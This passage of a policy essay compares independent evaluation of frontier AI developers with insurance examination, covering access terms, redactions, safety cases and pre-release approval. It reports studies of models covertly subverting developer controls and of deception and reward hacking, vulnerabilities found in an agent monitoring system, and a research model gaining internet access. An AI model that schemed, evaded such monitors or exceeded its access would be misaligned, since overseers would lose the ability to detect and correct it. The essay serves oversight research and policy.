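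Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners whom governments station in large banks. The daily work is similar, but the evaluators lack the examiners' authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, whereas METR works inside Anthropic with the company's consent. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but METR's access comes from agreements between the two organizations.

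Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, though its announcement said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

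An examination can still be sound when the examined company pays for it. In many states, insurers pay for their own market conduct examinations, but the state chooses the examiners and receives the report. Anthropic itself chooses its examiners and decides who receives their reports.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12, 2026, to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

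The terms differ among the four. The table draws on Transluce's announcement, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
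| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety documents |
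| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | OpenAI's models, through Goodfire's interpretability tools |

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to fix problems, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, which seems accurate. The work may make the models safer, but it isn't an examination in the sense that a rate review is.

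The other three evaluators control their own conclusions but not all of the supporting evidence, since OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports. OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research says OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable, and that Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

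That last rule keeps the most important findings from the public. An internal model may be more capable than anything on sale, and Apollo Research argued for embedding evaluators partly on the grounds that such models can do harm before release. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model but catch it in a released one, the public report will include only the reassuring result for the released model. The committee will know about both results, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

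Apollo Research also agreed not to publish anything an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report that it declined. The rule protects readers from office rumors, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

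Employees may have become more careful too. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the researcher's way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

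Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But the dispute was about what employees were allowed to disclose, and evaluators who rely on interviews need employees to know those limits.

### What Anthropic's internal data revealed

Before it announced METR's employee-like access, Anthropic had opened its records to METR for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

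Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR examined Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

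*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR never tried the unreleased models and didn't ask to. In the terms used earlier, nearly everything METR learned came from outside-the-box access.

The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

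Internal data mattered here because a single jump and a lasting acceleration look alike at first. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, and then one model gains an extra 10. The next year adds 10 points if the old pace resumes, or 20 if the pace has doubled. Scores from later models are needed to tell the two cases apart, and Anthropic had later models that it hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader with only the public models could still argue for a single jump. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

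METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this a guess. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for it to run.

The same access let METR compare two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that it seemed plausible the company's overall speedup exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the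 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as roughly two than as less than two. Anthropic's published sentence was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader would take "not yet" to mean that the company was some way from two, when the uncertainty in the estimate was many times larger than the remaining gap.

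This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

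An examiner had to read both versions of the report to find the differences, which no number of queries to the public models would have exposed.

### Who gets to check the checker

METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

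Access was also limited. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work. It noted that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, a risk that a state insurance examiner doesn't face.

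A committee of the British House of Commons tried to see the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on December 4, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White acknowledged that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a reason not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

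Insurance departments already read secret pricing formulas while bound to keep them confidential. Anthropic's reason is a strong argument against publication but a weak one against disclosure to a reader bound to secrecy. It still has some weight in that case, because each additional reader could leak the material, and a parliamentary committee has less practice than an insurance department in guarding technical files.

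### Safety cases

OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which serve some of the same purposes as an insurer's explanatory memorandum. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

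Apollo Research's pilot shows what the parts of such an argument might look like. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its developer's controls.
2. Strong tests do not draw out such behavior.
3. The model has not attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about it, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

The claims depend on each other. Suppose OpenAI's monitors have flagged no attempts during internal use. If there were three attempts and the monitors had a 90 percent chance of catching each one independently, the chance of missing them all would be 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If they had only a 10 percent chance of catching each one, it would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. A clean record therefore supports the third claim only to the extent that someone has shown the monitors work.

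Systems for monitoring AI agents may not work as well as a developer thinks. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

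Like prior approval, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to go ahead. A reviewer can ask which step is weakest, much as a state reviewer questions a rational explanation in a filing. But OpenAI writes the case, chooses the standard and makes the decision. Transluce will read some of the documents but has no power to reject them.

### Levels of assurance

These arrangements have similar names, so readers of the final reports need a way to tell a thorough examination from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale for this. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

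Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and resembles the better outside evaluations that developers already allowed. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 is continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Governments might want that level before relying on verification in a treaty.

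The scale rates confidence in the audit, so an audit of a dangerous model could still rate highly. The scale is useful because evaluators must disclose how much they took on trust. A six-week pilot in which the developer approves each access request can't reach the upper levels, however skilled the evaluators are. METR's work at Anthropic went deeper, but METR studied the data Anthropic chose to provide, and a company trying to deceive METR would have provided different data.

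Evaluators have begun to standardize the conditions of their work. Transluce plans to report the terms of its pilot under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. AEF-1 applies to the examination, and nobody has yet agreed on a standard for the models being examined.

### The debate on approval before release

A proposed federal bill would keep these examinations mostly voluntary. Politico published the bill on October 16, 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state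 laws, but Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Prior approval and the leaked bill differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under prior approval, an insurer that can't justify its rate can't use it unless a deemer deadline passes first. Under the leaked bill, a developer that can't show its model is safe could still release it if the government couldn't prove it was dangerous. Evidence about rare, catastrophic failures will usually be inconclusive, since thousands of clean tests are compatible with both a safe model and a dangerous one, so whoever bears the burden of proof will lose most of the hard cases.

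Opponents of approval before release can point to the delay it would cause. Florida took about seven and a half months to accept Verisk's updated hurricane model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and two newer versions by December. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic now makes as much progress in seven and a half months as it used to make in 15, so users would lose more by waiting than they would have two years ago. Faster progress would also make it more harmful to approve a dangerous model by mistake, and METR's figure doesn't show which loss is greater.

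Expertise is scarce, as it is in insurance departments. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question at one company. Florida's inspection of Verisk covered an entire model in five person-weeks, with five inspectors working for five days. METR and Apollo Research can't study every release from every developer this closely, and a government that hired their staff would leave fewer people to do the independent work. A licensing rule for evaluators might shrink the supply further at first, but without one a developer can look for the evaluator that is easiest to satisfy.

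Developers also worry about secrecy, since a government office holding the details of every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. On-site inspection, as in Florida, would avoid much of this risk.

The lack of an agreed standard is a harder objection to answer. An official told to approve only "safe" models would have to decide what "safe" means, and could approve everything or block models for political reasons. Insurance rating laws also began with vague terms, but regulators gave "excessive" and "inadequate" workable meanings over many years. Those regulators had claims data, and their errors usually caused financial losses rather than deaths. A legislature could begin with a few specific tests, such as whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and leave the rest for later, but the certificate would then cover only those tests.

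Approval before release can also come too late, because a company may already have spent months using the model internally, including to help build its successor. Brinsa makes this point about the models that METR saw only as entries in Anthropic's records. A rate has no effect until an insurer charges it, so insurance regulators never had to decide whether to review one while it was still internal to the company. OpenAI now reviews a model before its own staff can use it, which is better timing, but no outside authority takes part in the review.
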